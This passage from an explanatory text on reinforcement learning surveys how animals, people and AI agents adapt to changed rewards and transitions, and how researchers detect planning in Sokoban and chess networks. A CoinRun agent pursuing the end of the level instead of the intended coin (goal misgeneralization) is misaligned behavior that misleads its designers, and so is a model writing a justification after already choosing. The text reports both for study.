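Many neuroscientists think that dopamine neurons signal something like the TD error. If they signaled the error of one ordinary cached value, a cue for a devalued food should produce the same burst of dopamine as before, until the animal received that food again after the cue. In one experiment, rats had one lever for food and another for sugar, and ate their fill of one reward, which devalued it. On the first trial afterward, before any reward, the lever for the devalued reward produced less dopamine than the other. The model by Millidge and colleagues reproduces this result once they fit its weights to the data.

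The model also predicts that individual dopamine neurons should respond differently to different kinds of reward. Millidge and colleagues tested this with recordings from a monkey that saw signals for juice or banana. The type of reward significantly affected the responses of seven of the 19 neurons, most of which seemed to carry a mixture of the two errors. Millidge and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, since it comes from one animal.

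Evidence from a human brain signal suggests the opposite. The reward positivity is a change in electrical activity on the scalp about a quarter of a second after good news, and some researchers link it to dopamine. Shaffer, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *The reward positivity is insensitive to reinforcer devaluation*, measured it in 31 hungry people who opened doors on a screen to win a sweet or a savory snack. They then ate one of the snacks until they could eat no more, and played again. They rated that snack as less pleasant and changed how they chose doors, but the scalp signal after winning it did not change significantly.

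We would expect this if the signal reflected a cached value while another process guided the choices. But a study of 31 people could easily miss a small change, and a scalp recording of people's reactions to a result is a very indirect measure of dopamine. The rat experiment measured dopamine itself, and did so when a lever signaled a possible reward, so the two findings may not conflict.

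## What happens when the environment changes

When the exit's reward fell from 1 to 0.2, the agent with a successor representation chose correctly at once, because its table of expected visits was still right. A change in which states lead to which others can make that table wrong.

Suppose leaving s5 gives a reward of 1 again, but s4 now leads to an empty exit instead of s5, and the episode ends there with no reward. We place the agent in s4 repeatedly until it has learned this, then put it back in s1. This tests transition revaluation, because a transition has changed while the rewards have stayed the same.

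Going on from s1 is now worth nothing, so the agent should take the early reward of 0.5. An agent with cached values has lowered only V(s4). It still stores 0.656 for going on, so it goes on. An agent with a successor representation makes the same mistake. It has removed s5 from its row for s4, but its row for s1 still contains 0.656 discounted visits to s5, and multiplying them by the reward of 1 gives 0.656. An agent that chains single steps gets the right answer, because its model leads from s1 through s2, s3 and s4 to the empty exit, which gives a value of 0.

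The agent with cached values and the agent with a successor representation both have to walk the row to correct the mistake. With TD(0) and a learning rate of 0.5, the value of going on falls to 0.574 on the third pass for both agents and to 0.451 on the fourth, when they switch. The figures match because the entry for s5 in each row of the successor representation's table follows the same update as a cached value.

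Before those passes, the successor table doesn't describe any possible environment. If we recovered the one-step probabilities from it, we would get 1 for the step from s3 to s4 and 0.9 for a step from s3 to s5, which add up to more than 1.

### A reward off the usual route

A successor representation can also fail when a new reward is somewhere the agent doesn't normally go. Suppose we restore the original row and add a side door from s3 to a cupboard. Leaving the cupboard ends the episode with no reward, so the agent has learned to walk past the door. The early reward in s1 is now 0.7, which is more than the 0.656 for going on.

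We then put a reward of 2 in the cupboard and start the agent there so that it discovers the reward. The best course from s1 is now to go on and use the door, which is worth 0.9³ × 2, or 1.458. The agent has learned that the cupboard has a reward of 2, but its row for s1 contains no visits to the cupboard, so it multiplies 2 by 0 and still takes the 0.7.

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, call this policy revaluation, because the new reward changes what the agent should do along the way. An agent with a one-step model can also get the value wrong. If it assumes it will walk past the door as usual, it will calculate 0.656 again. To get 1.458, it has to reconsider its choice in s3 as well as follow the steps.

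The table gives the value each agent would assign to going on from s1 immediately after each change. The bottom row is correct.

| What the agent uses | Exit reward cut to 0.2 | s4 leads to an empty exit | Reward of 2 in the cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached value | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| Successor representation | 0.131 | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| One-step model with old habits | 0.131 | 0 | 0.656 |
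| One-step model with the best action at each step | 0.131 | 0 | 1.458 |

Russek and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes, and an agent that failed did so whatever its learning rate and other settings. In their detour test, they started the agent next to a new barrier and let it learn that the way was closed. When returned to the original start, the agent with a successor representation still headed for the barrier. There is some evidence that animals can take the detour without further practice, so Russek and colleagues concluded that an ordinary successor representation can't fully explain flexible behavior in animals.

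### How people respond to the two kinds of change

People seem to adjust to both kinds of change, but not equally well. In an experiment that Ida Momennejad and colleagues published in 2017, 58 people saw two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then saw only the last two pictures of each sequence, where either the rewards had swapped places (reward revaluation) or the final pictures had swapped places and kept their rewards (transition revaluation). Either change should have reversed people's preference between the two opening pictures.

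Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen (2024) explain in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* why the result was hard to explain with existing theories. People adjusted far more than they could have with cached values, but less than they would have with a perfect one-step model. A mixture of the two could explain partial adjustment, but not why people did slightly better after reward revaluation. Momennejad and colleagues therefore proposed that people combine a one-step model with a successor representation.

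A simpler explanation is that people learn about new rewards faster than about new transitions. To test this, Momennejad and colleagues ran a second experiment that included policy revaluation, where people only have to learn about a new reward. Fewer people switched to the better choice after policy revaluation than after ordinary reward revaluation, as a successor representation predicts.

A later and larger experiment did not find this difference. In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) asked people to search a virtual apartment for cash. After 24 runs from the start, participants made nine runs that began partway through, where they could discover a change. They then returned to the start and chose a route without learning how much it paid.

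A group of 130 people who drank little performed about as well after policy revaluation as after reward revaluation. But after transition revaluation, they changed their route no more often than in a control condition where the best route stayed the same. They had experienced each changed step only about three times, so they may not have learned it well.

Musial and colleagues suggest that people may store a successor representation for random behavior instead of for their usual route. In the row of five states, suppose the table is calculated for an agent that uses the side door half the time. Its row for s1 contains 0.365 visits to the cupboard and 0.328 to s5. With the new reward, the estimated value of going on is 0.365 × 2 + 0.328 × 1, or about 1.06. This is less than the true value of 1.458 but more than the early reward of 0.7, so the agent chooses correctly. The table still fails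 when s4 leads somewhere new.

This model fitted people's choices somewhat better than a one-step model that learns faster about rewards than about transitions. People also answered faster after a transition change (529 milliseconds on average) than after a reward change (576), which is hard to explain if they were working through the new route. But Musial and colleagues proposed the model after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that their data can't rule out the alternative. Another possibility is that people store individual experiences and retrieve similar ones. Giallanza and colleagues reproduced the 2017 results with a neural network that works this way, without an explicit successor table.

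Context may matter too. In a virtual bar, other participants collected drinks instead of cash, and both the light and heavy drinkers among them seemed to rely more on cached values.

### Updating the values before the next choice

An agent with cached values can pass all of these tests if it has time to update those values between choices, as Dyna does by replaying remembered steps. After the agent learns that s4 leads to an empty exit, it could replay its steps from s3, s2 and s1, in that order. With a learning rate of 1, the value of going on would fall to 0 after these three updates. When the agent next reached s1, it would compare 0 with 0.5 and take the early reward, with no lookahead at that moment.

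How well an agent adapts to a change depends partly on how much experience it replays. In the policy revaluation maze, Russek and colleagues let an agent replay 10,000 remembered steps after it found the new reward. Both Dyna with cached values and a version of Dyna that updated a successor representation solved all three tests when given enough replay. With too little, the agent with cached values failed every test, but the one with a successor representation could still adapt to a new reward on a familiar route.

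Replay can only help with changes the agent knows about. Sutton and Barto demonstrate this with two mazes. In the blocking maze, a short path around the right of a barrier closes after 1,000 steps, and a longer path opens on the left. A Dyna agent tries the old path, finds it blocked, and eventually discovers the new one.

In the shortcut maze, the agent started with a long path around the left. After 3,000 steps, a shorter path opened on the right, while the old one stayed open. The ordinary Dyna agent never switched to the shorter path. Its model still had a wall where the shortcut had opened, and every replay reinforced the value of the old path. Occasional random moves were very unlikely to take the agent all the way to the new opening.

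Sutton and Barto address this by adding a bonus for actions the agent hasn't tried recently. During replay, the agent treats a reward of r as if it were r + κ√τ, where τ is the number of steps since it last tried that action and κ is a small constant. An action therefore becomes more attractive the longer it goes untried. This agent found the shortcut, but it also sometimes checked places where nothing had changed.

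Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014), in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, tested whether people update stored values between choices. Students first learned that option A on an opening screen led to a green screen and option B to a blue one. They then chose on the opening screen alone, where A paid 2 cents and B paid 1 cent, and nearly always picked A. Next, they chose only on the colored screens and learned that the blue screen paid 10 or 25 cents and the green one 1 or 2. Finally, they made ten more choices on the opening screen without seeing their earnings.

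These last choices again paid only 2 cents or 1 cent and did not lead to a colored screen, so someone who planned correctly would have kept choosing A. But the students chose B 56% of the time, up from 12%. Dyna can explain this, because replay would have raised B's stored value by including the rewards on the blue screen, and the agent can't remove those rewards from the value when they no longer count.

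Three variations suggest that the students did this work before the final choices:

- Students who had to count tones while learning about the colored screens chose B only 41% of the time.
- In a separate experiment, all the students counted tones at that stage. Those who then rested for three minutes while listening to piano music chose B 54% of the time, compared with 40% for those who went straight on.
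- Counting tones during the final choices made no detectable difference, even with clearer instructions that later screens no longer affected earnings.

If the students had been planning during the final choices, the tones should have interfered. The experiments didn't observe replay directly, and some students may have used the three-minute rest to think ahead deliberately. Even those students could then have made the final choices from a stored preference.

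### Agents that have a model and still fail to adapt

*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) tests whether artificial agents with a learned model can handle such changes, as we might expect them to. Its procedure, Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), changes a reward rather than a transition, which should be easier to handle.

The environment has two goals at opposite ends. The agent first learns that the first goal gives a reward of 4 and the second gives 2, so from most places it heads for the first. The researchers then cut the first goal's reward to 1, confine the agent to a small area around that goal, and train it there. Finally, they start it between the two goals and measure how much more training it needs before it reliably heads for the second. Its score, the LoCA regret, counts the additional training steps, weighted by how often the agent still fails. An agent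 that makes full use of an accurate model scores 0.

MuZero, a Google DeepMind program, learns a model and searches with it before every action. It had achieved the best results of its time on Atari games. In a simple task with an underpowered car on a hill, its LoCA regret was about 2,240 with the best settings and over 6,000 with some others. Sarsa, which has no model, had a regret of 7,300. Doubling MuZero's search before each action made little difference.

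Tests in a small grid suggest one reason. An agent with a one-step model scored about 1,700, where lower is better. Similar agents whose models predicted two and five steps ahead scored about 25,000 and 35,000, and Q-learning, which has no model, scored about 40,000. Where an agent will be in five steps depends on how it acts along the way, so a five-step prediction reflects the old policy, as a successor representation does. The longer predictions helped the agents learn their original task faster, so these agents would have looked better in a test on one unchanging task.

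Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) made the test stricter in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. To pass, an agent now had to change its behavior everywhere while still training only near the devalued goal. Two well-known agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2, failed on a simulated robot arm. PlaNet searches with its model when it acts, while DreamerV2 uses its model to train a policy, so the problem wasn't specific to one way of using a model.

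Both agents train their models on a large store of past experience called a replay buffer. After the change, the buffer still contained many examples of the old reward. In the row of five states, suppose nine of every ten steps from s4 in the buffer still lead to s5, and one leads to the empty exit. V(s4) would then settle around 0.81, and going on from s1 would be worth 0.59. The agent would keep choosing to go on, even though it had experienced the change many times.

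After the buffer was cleared, DreamerV2 learned the new reward correctly but forgot the rewards elsewhere, because it was no longer training on them. Neural networks are prone to this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, because training on one situation alters weights that the network also uses for others. Wan and colleagues did get a simpler agent to adapt. It used a one-step model and a representation in which learning about one state affected only a few others.

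*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to keep neural networks up to date. When a new experience arrives and the buffer already holds enough experiences of similar states, the method deletes the oldest of these similar experiences. The agent therefore discards old information about the place that has changed and keeps what it knows about everywhere else.

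With an ordinary large buffer, DreamerV2's model predicted a reward of about 2.5 at the devalued goal, still more than the 2 at the other goal. With local forgetting, it predicted about 1, and the agent reached nearly the best possible performance. PlaNet and a neural-network version of Dyna also adapted. In the car task, Dyna needed about 30,000 stored experiences, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer.

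Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only changes in reward, in tasks where random exploration was enough to find everything. Their robot arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a goal. If the transitions changed, the method might have to relearn which states are similar, because it measures similarity by how few actions separate two states.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) tested how agents adapt to new barriers and shortcuts. In one case, DreamerV2 failed to adapt because its model kept predicting harm from lava. DreamerV2 trains its policy only on imagined experience and updates that policy hundreds of times for each model update, so it kept training on outdated predictions. Similarly, in Sutton's shortcut maze, more replay made the agent less likely to discover the change.

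But a model can also speed up adaptation. WorldCloner, another agent in the same work, used imagined experience for only 40% of its training and adapted to every change more efficiently than a network without a model. Even so, two of the methods tested needed more than 25,000 steps to react to a new shortcut.

An agent's model can also reveal a change before the agent adapts to it. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) compared the predictions of DreamerV3, DreamerV2's successor, with measurements from simulated robots. The predictions matched closely until the researchers abruptly changed the simulation. When a change was local, predictions for many other parts of the robot stayed accurate, so the errors could help locate the problem. An agent that has stopped learning could use such errors to raise an alarm while still choosing the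 same actions.

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes agents that continue training. An agent controlling a real model car needed about 10,000 steps to adapt to one change in the car's handling, and about 40,000 to adapt from a simulation to the real car. The agent practiced under the new conditions throughout, so these figures measure how quickly it could relearn, but not whether it could work out the distant consequences of a change it had seen in only one place.

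### The coin at the end of the level

All the agents that failed these tests had outdated or missing information, but a trained network can also fail when everything it needs is on the screen. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported an experiment with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still avoided obstacles skillfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

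This is called goal misgeneralization, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but the goal its designers intended did not. The coin still gave the same reward. But in training the coin had always been at the end of the level, so the agent got the same reward whether it was heading for the coin or for the end.

The agent's training used a critic, whose values were ambiguous in the same way. A critic that gave high values to positions near the coin would have predicted the training rewards as well as one that gave high values to positions near the end of the level. The researchers therefore couldn't have told from a low TD error which of these the critic had learned. A higher discount factor wouldn't have helped, because it would have raised the value of approaching the coin and the end of the level by the same amount. But when the researchers placed the coin at random in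 a small share of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to collect it.

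## Systems trained without a model that behave as if they plan

So far we have mostly known how an agent worked before testing it. With an animal or a large neural network, we have to infer how it works from its behavior. We may mistake an agent that only reads off stored values for one that plans, because it may pass a test meant to detect planning. We may also overlook planning in a network that learned without a model but still works out future moves internally.

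### The two-step task

A devaluation experiment changes an outcome once and measures the effect. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that gives similar information on every trial. The task has become a standard way to look for planning in people.

Each of 17 people completed about 200 trials. In each trial, they first chose between two options, A and B. Option A led to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, and option B did the reverse. On either screen they chose again, between two options that each had some chance of paying money. These chances drifted slowly, so people had to keep learning.

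Suppose someone picks A, lands on the blue screen by the rare route, and wins. A learner that only strengthens rewarded choices will be more likely to pick A again. A planner will raise its estimate of the blue screen's value, and since B usually leads there, it will be more likely to switch to B.

| Result after choosing A | Simple cached values | Planning with a one-step model |
|---|---|---|
| Win on pink (common) | More likely to repeat A | More likely to repeat A |
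| Win on blue (rare) | More likely to repeat A | Less likely to repeat A |
| No win on pink (common) | Less likely to repeat A | Less likely to repeat A |
| No win on blue (rare) | Less likely to repeat A | More likely to repeat A |

The sign of planning is therefore that a rare transition reverses the effect of a reward. People's choices showed this pattern, but a win also made them more likely to repeat their first choice overall. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% on cached values and 39% on planning. A brain signal that researchers had linked to errors in cached values also reflected both strategies.

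### Passing the test without planning

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed that an agent can produce the planning pattern from cached values alone if its state includes the result of the last trial. They used a simplified task with no second choice. One screen paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swapped from time to time. The common transitions had a probability of 80%.

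The agent treated the choice between A and B as four different situations, depending on which screen had come last and whether it had won there. It learned separate values for A and B in each situation through ordinary model-free updates. It came to choose A after a win on pink or a loss on blue, and B after a win on blue or a loss on pink. A planner would show the same pattern, but this agent never predicts where A or B leads.

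The rule works because a win on blue is evidence that blue is currently the better screen. An agent that follows it picks the better option on 80% of trials and wins about 61% of the time, ignoring the moments when the screens swap. In the simulations, the simple cached learner won 59% of the time and the planner 65%. The agent doesn't need to relearn anything after a swap because the evidence of the swap is part of its state, like the sign in s1 that displayed the reward at the exit.

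We can distinguish this agent from a planner by looking at earlier trials, since only the last trial affects its choice. A second agent was harder to distinguish. It kept a running estimate of which screen was currently better and responded to each estimate in a fixed way. It won about as often as the planner, and earlier trials influenced its choices in much the same way. It had a kind of model of how the rewards swap, but it didn't use a model to simulate its actions. Researchers could separate it from a planner by comparing how well a model of each fitted the choices, but they would have to think of this alternative first.

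This doesn't overturn the result in people. In the original task, a single win is weak evidence about which first choice is better, so the first agent produced only a weak version of the pattern. People are also usually told in advance how the transitions work. But planning brought almost no benefit in the original task, where the planner and the simple cached learner each won on about 56% of trials. Animals need a version that rewards good choices, and they may practise long enough to learn the shortcuts.

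One remedy is to reverse the transitions. If A now usually leads to blue, the right choice after a win on blue is A, but the fixed rule still gives B. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) used a version with announced reversals. The first few reversals are the most informative, because an agent that meets many can add the current arrangement to its state and learn values for eight situations instead of four.

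### Networks that adapt while their weights stay fixed

Akam and colleagues chose what their agents would remember, but a recurrent network can learn what to store. It carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next, so its response can depend on earlier events as well as the present input.

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes a recurrent network trained on a modified two-step task with a model-free actor-critic method. After training, its choices showed the pattern associated with planning. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) explains the general method, meta-reinforcement learning. Training slowly adjusts the network's weights over many tasks that share a structure. The network can then adapt to a new task of the same kind with its weights fixed, because its changing activity acts as a fast learning algorithm.

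This qualifies what we found about frozen agents. In the row of five states, a frozen agent with a table kept heading for the exit after the exit's reward fell to 0.2. Suppose we trained a recurrent network on many such rows, each with a different exit reward, and let it pass through each row several times. It could collect 0.2 once, keep that information in its hidden state, and take the early reward of 0.5 on the next pass.

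Such a network might have learned to simulate the row. It might equally have learned to respond to a poor result at the exit by taking the early reward next time, which is the kind of rule Akam and colleagues described. We can't tell which from its choices in the familiar task, so we need to look inside the network.

### A Sokoban agent that forms plans

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Each level had four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level impossible. The agent lost 0.01 for each step and gained 1 for pushing a box onto a target, plus 10 for finishing the level.

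The agent used a 2019 design called DRC, a three-layer recurrent network that runs three times before each move. It trained with an actor-critic method for 250 million steps of experience, with a discount factor of 0.97. The developers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure. It solved 97.3% of new levels.

Earlier researchers had noticed that DRC agents solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps at the start. This suggests planning, though the network could have been using the time for something else. Bush and colleagues therefore set three conditions. A planning agent must form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions. It must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does.

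The researchers looked for plans using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it again, and from which side. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and in which direction. The researchers took the correct answers from what the agent did in the rest of the game.

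Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer held for a single square. In the middle layer, the box probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each direction on the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and false predictions. A probe given the contents of that square and its eight neighbours, instead of the network's activity, scored only about 0.4.

When the researchers drew the predicted pushes on the board, the pushes usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. As the network ran, several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that looks for a path from both ends. In some levels the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, its plans became better predictions of what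 it later did.

The second condition, evaluation, has the weakest support because the evidence for it is mostly examples like the blocked route. The third has much stronger support because the researchers changed the plans and watched what happened. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activity along the short route, and its pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one.

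| What the researchers redirected | Took the long route | With random patterns instead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the three layers. The plans also appeared at about the same stage of training as the ability to benefit from extra time. Bush and colleagues found similar signs in DRC agents of other sizes, and preliminary signs in an ordinary network without recurrence. They leave open whether agents in general learn to plan like this.

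In the row of five states, deleting the critic left a reactive policy. The Sokoban agent also trained with a critic, but if we deleted it, the agent would still form a plan before moving. A network trained without a model or a search procedure can therefore learn a policy that is not reactive.

### How the network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own agent of the same design. Their probe predicted at least 90% of its box moves 50 steps ahead. Making the agent wait for six steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. In the levels it solved only with this extra time, the agent without it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. An early push brings a reward sooner but can block the other boxes, so waiting made the agent less short-sighted.

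The agent had also learned to give itself time to plan. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, mostly in the first five steps of a level, even though every step reduced its reward. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers made it wait six steps before acting, about 75% of the early circles disappeared.

However, they found no value attached to each plan and no sign that the agent held rival plans at the same time. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent refines one plan and doesn't search in the strict sense of generating several and picking the best.

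*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same network, revises this account. The network's memory has 96 channels, each holding a number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square usually means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Clearing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

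The weights between these channels extend a route by one square in the direction of the push. They therefore encode part of a transition model, although nobody trained the network to predict the next board. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along a route and erase it. Two routes for the same box can coexist, each suppressing the other until only one remains. The same mechanisms appeared in four other networks that the researchers trained separately.

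This meets our definition of lookahead, since the network works out possible routes before it moves and chooses between them by where they lead. But the strength of a route does not measure its discounted reward. The network tends to choose shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers could make the agent take a longer route by exploiting this. The theorems about general agents leave open whether an agent uses the model that its policy encodes, but researchers found that this network does use a partial model.

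### Chess without search

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search through possible games, but the network can also play alone by choosing the move it rates highest. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) had the network play alone on the chess site Lichess, where it reached ratings between about 2,100 and 2,300, depending on the time limit. The average player on the site is rated well below that. Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a network to reproduce the evaluations of Stockfish, a conventional engine, and it reached a similar strength.

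Both networks depended on a model during training. Leela's learned to match the results of searches that used the rules of chess, and the other learned from Stockfish, which also searches. They show that a network can store much of what search finds and play well without searching, but they don't show what an agent can learn from trial and error alone.

Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for lookahead inside Leela's network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They used puzzles that it solves and a weaker network finds hard. The typical solution has a move by the player, a reply, and a second move by the player. Three kinds of evidence pointed to this second move:

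- The researchers replaced the network's activity for one square with its activity from a slightly altered position. Doing this for the square where the second move would land had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first.
- One part of the network carried information from that square back to the square where the first move would land, and cutting this single link often made the right first move less likely.
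- A probe could predict the second move from the network's activity, with an accuracy of about 90%.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this to longer puzzles. The network held some information about the player's fourth move, with three replies in between, but the signal was weak. It also appeared to consider alternative lines. When Cruz disrupted the squares that mattered for one line, the network often switched to the other. However, the results depended heavily on the type of position. The player's third move had a strong effect in some puzzles and almost none in others.

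The network can also look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues found the move the network would play if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer had the right move and the final output did not. All three kinds of evidence for lookahead were still present in these puzzles, though the effects were somewhat weaker. In 87% of them the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

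The researchers suspected that the network had learned a preference for safe play, which helps in most games but hurts in these positions. When they shifted the network's activity away from its response to the opponent's threats, it solved about 72% of the puzzles. The search that the network learned to imitate would have put 93% of its weight on the right move in these positions, so the training target did not cause the failures.

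Leela has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97% of these puzzles, this estimate was higher after the right move than after the move the network chose. A one-move lookahead comparing the two estimates would usually have corrected the mistake.

### Reasoning in text

A language model that reasons in text before it acts can carry out lookahead in that text. Given a Sokoban level, it might write out where two possible pushes lead, find that one traps a box in a corner, and choose the other.

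It makes no difference whether the model learned to do this from human writing, from a score at the end of each task, or with the help of a critic. If it produces each word without simulating what will follow, its policy for words is reactive, but its policy for moves in the puzzle is not, because the model writes a chain of words about possible outcomes before each move. The text stores intermediate results for later steps to use, as the Sokoban agent's memory does.

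Sandmann and colleagues similarly describe such models as policies that guide a search through possible chains of thought. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on the successful chains, much as Leela's network is trained on the results of its own searches.

Reasoning in text counts as lookahead only if the model predicts future outcomes in the text and its action depends on those predictions. A model that applies a remembered rule, such as "never push a box into a corner", has not predicted any outcome. A model could also choose a move first and then write a justification. One way to check is to change a predicted outcome in the text and see whether the move changes.

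### Telling the cases apart

Revaluation tests work best when the change is new to the agent. The two-step task repeats the same kinds of change hundreds of times, which is enough for an agent to learn a fixed response to each. Success after a new change is harder to explain by fixed responses, though a successor representation or replay could still explain it.

If an agent does better when given extra computing time, it must be computing something useful when it chooses, because a table gives the same answer however long we wait. It may only be getting a more accurate reading of the board. The case for planning is stronger in Sokoban, because the agent's plans themselves improved during the extra time. A lack of improvement is only weak evidence against planning, because some networks can't use extra time. Leela's network, for example, runs through its 15 layers just once, and it still shows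 signs of lookahead.

Probes can also mislead, because a probe may predict an agent's future moves even when the agent holds no information about them. The agent in the five-by-five grid stores only action values, but a probe that sees which cell it occupies could learn to predict its next three moves, because the same cell always leads to the same path. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, therefore require that an equally simple probe can't get the same information directly from the input. They also discuss interventions as a way to check whether the network uses what the probe finds.

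The Sokoban agent passes both checks. Predictions from the input alone were much poorer, and changing the agent's plan changed its route. An intervention can also show that some of what a probe finds is irrelevant. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues redirected their own agent in at most 21% of cases by changing what it represented about its future steps, but in 82% by changing what it represented about the boxes. The agent's plan was mainly about where the boxes would go, even though a probe could also find its future steps.

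## What foresight means, tested on apes and ravens that save tools

Researchers could look inside the Sokoban agent to check whether it was planning. With apes and ravens, they usually have only behavior as evidence, so their conclusions depend heavily on how they define foresight.

An agent has foresight in the behavioral sense if its current action is right because of later outcomes it can't yet perceive. It has foresight in the simulation sense if it represents a possible future and acts because of what happens in it. In the row of five states, the agent with stored action values has foresight only in the behavioral sense, because it chooses by comparing two of those values.

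### Three definitions

*Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (Osvath and Kabadayi, 2018) defines flexible planning by behavior. Under this definition, an animal plans flexibly if it makes choices about a future it can't currently perceive and has no inborn tendency toward that kind of behavior. The second condition excludes instincts, such as a bird's habit of storing food. It also excludes any forethought involved in storing food, because an observer can't easily separate it from the instinct. A trained agent that picks actions from a table meets both conditions, because the definition doesn't cover what happens inside the animal.

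For the psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis, foresight requires the ability to imagine particular future events, which is part of what they call mental time travel. Davies and Clayton (2024), in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, describe mental time travel as reconstructing one's past experiences and envisioning oneself in possible future ones. Remembering the past and imagining the future seem to depend on each other. After a viral infection effectively destroyed his hippocampus, Clive Wearing can still play the organ and conduct a choir, but he can neither remember what happened seconds ago nor imagine his future. Suddendorf and Corballis's definition excludes the agent with the table, but it is hard to apply to an ape, because the evidence that people consciously relive events comes mainly from what they tell us.

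According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can override what they want now to provide for something they will want later. Researchers test it by looking for an animal that acts for a need it doesn't yet feel. A hungry ape that saves a tool for getting grapes doesn't pass this test, because it already wants the grapes. But the test is only informative if we can rule out instinct, since an animal that hoards food by instinct when full would also pass.

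| Case | Unseen future, no predisposition | Imagined event | Need not yet felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full squirrel buries nuts by instinct | No | No | Yes |
| A trained agent gives up 0.5 now for 1 later | Yes | No | No |
| A hungry traveler pictures a long train ride and packs food | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same traveler does this after a large meal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of the experiments follow a design that Wolfgang Köhler proposed in the 1920s. He had seen chimpanzees prepare for things they were about to do, but always with the reward in view. His design, as Osvath and Persson (2013) describe it in *Great apes can defer exchange*, puts the reward in one room and the means of getting it in another, and gives the animal access to them at different times. Kabadayi (2017), in *Planning and inhibition in corvids*, includes this separation in the definition of planning, which is a decision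 that affects later outcomes somewhere else.

Researchers call such a task a spoon test, after an Estonian folktale. A girl dreams of a party where she can't eat the dessert because she has no spoon, so the next night she takes a spoon to bed.

### Apes that kept a tool overnight

Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes save tools for future use*, gave bonobos and orangutans a test of this kind. Each ape first learned to release grapes from a container by inserting a plastic pipe. In the test, as Science News' *Mental Leap* describes it, the ape entered a room with the container, the pipe and three useless objects, but a clear panel blocked the container. The ape then had to leave for an hour, while the researchers removed the panel and any objects the ape had left behind. The ape could get the grapes only if it had taken the pipe away and brought it back.

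Three bonobos and three orangutans had 16 tries each. On average they succeeded 7 times, but one ape succeeded 15 times and another only twice. The best bonobo and the best orangutan then waited 14 hours, overnight, and still succeeded about half the time. In another experiment, the apes needed a hook to reach a bottle, and they chose one without seeing the apparatus. One orangutan returned with the wrong tool and reshaped it into one that worked. Mulcahy found this the most impressive result, although it happened only once.

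Daniel Povinelli, who studies ape cognition, told Science News that association could explain the results. The apes had trained with the pipe and had no experience with the other objects. Most of them didn't bring the pipe back consistently until halfway through the experiment, as we would expect if they were still learning that having it leads to grapes.

### Ravens with stones and tokens

Kabadayi and Osvath repeated the test with five hand-raised ravens, four in a tool-use task and four in a bartering task (*Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, 2017). Wild ravens don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter, so neither task draws on an obvious instinct.

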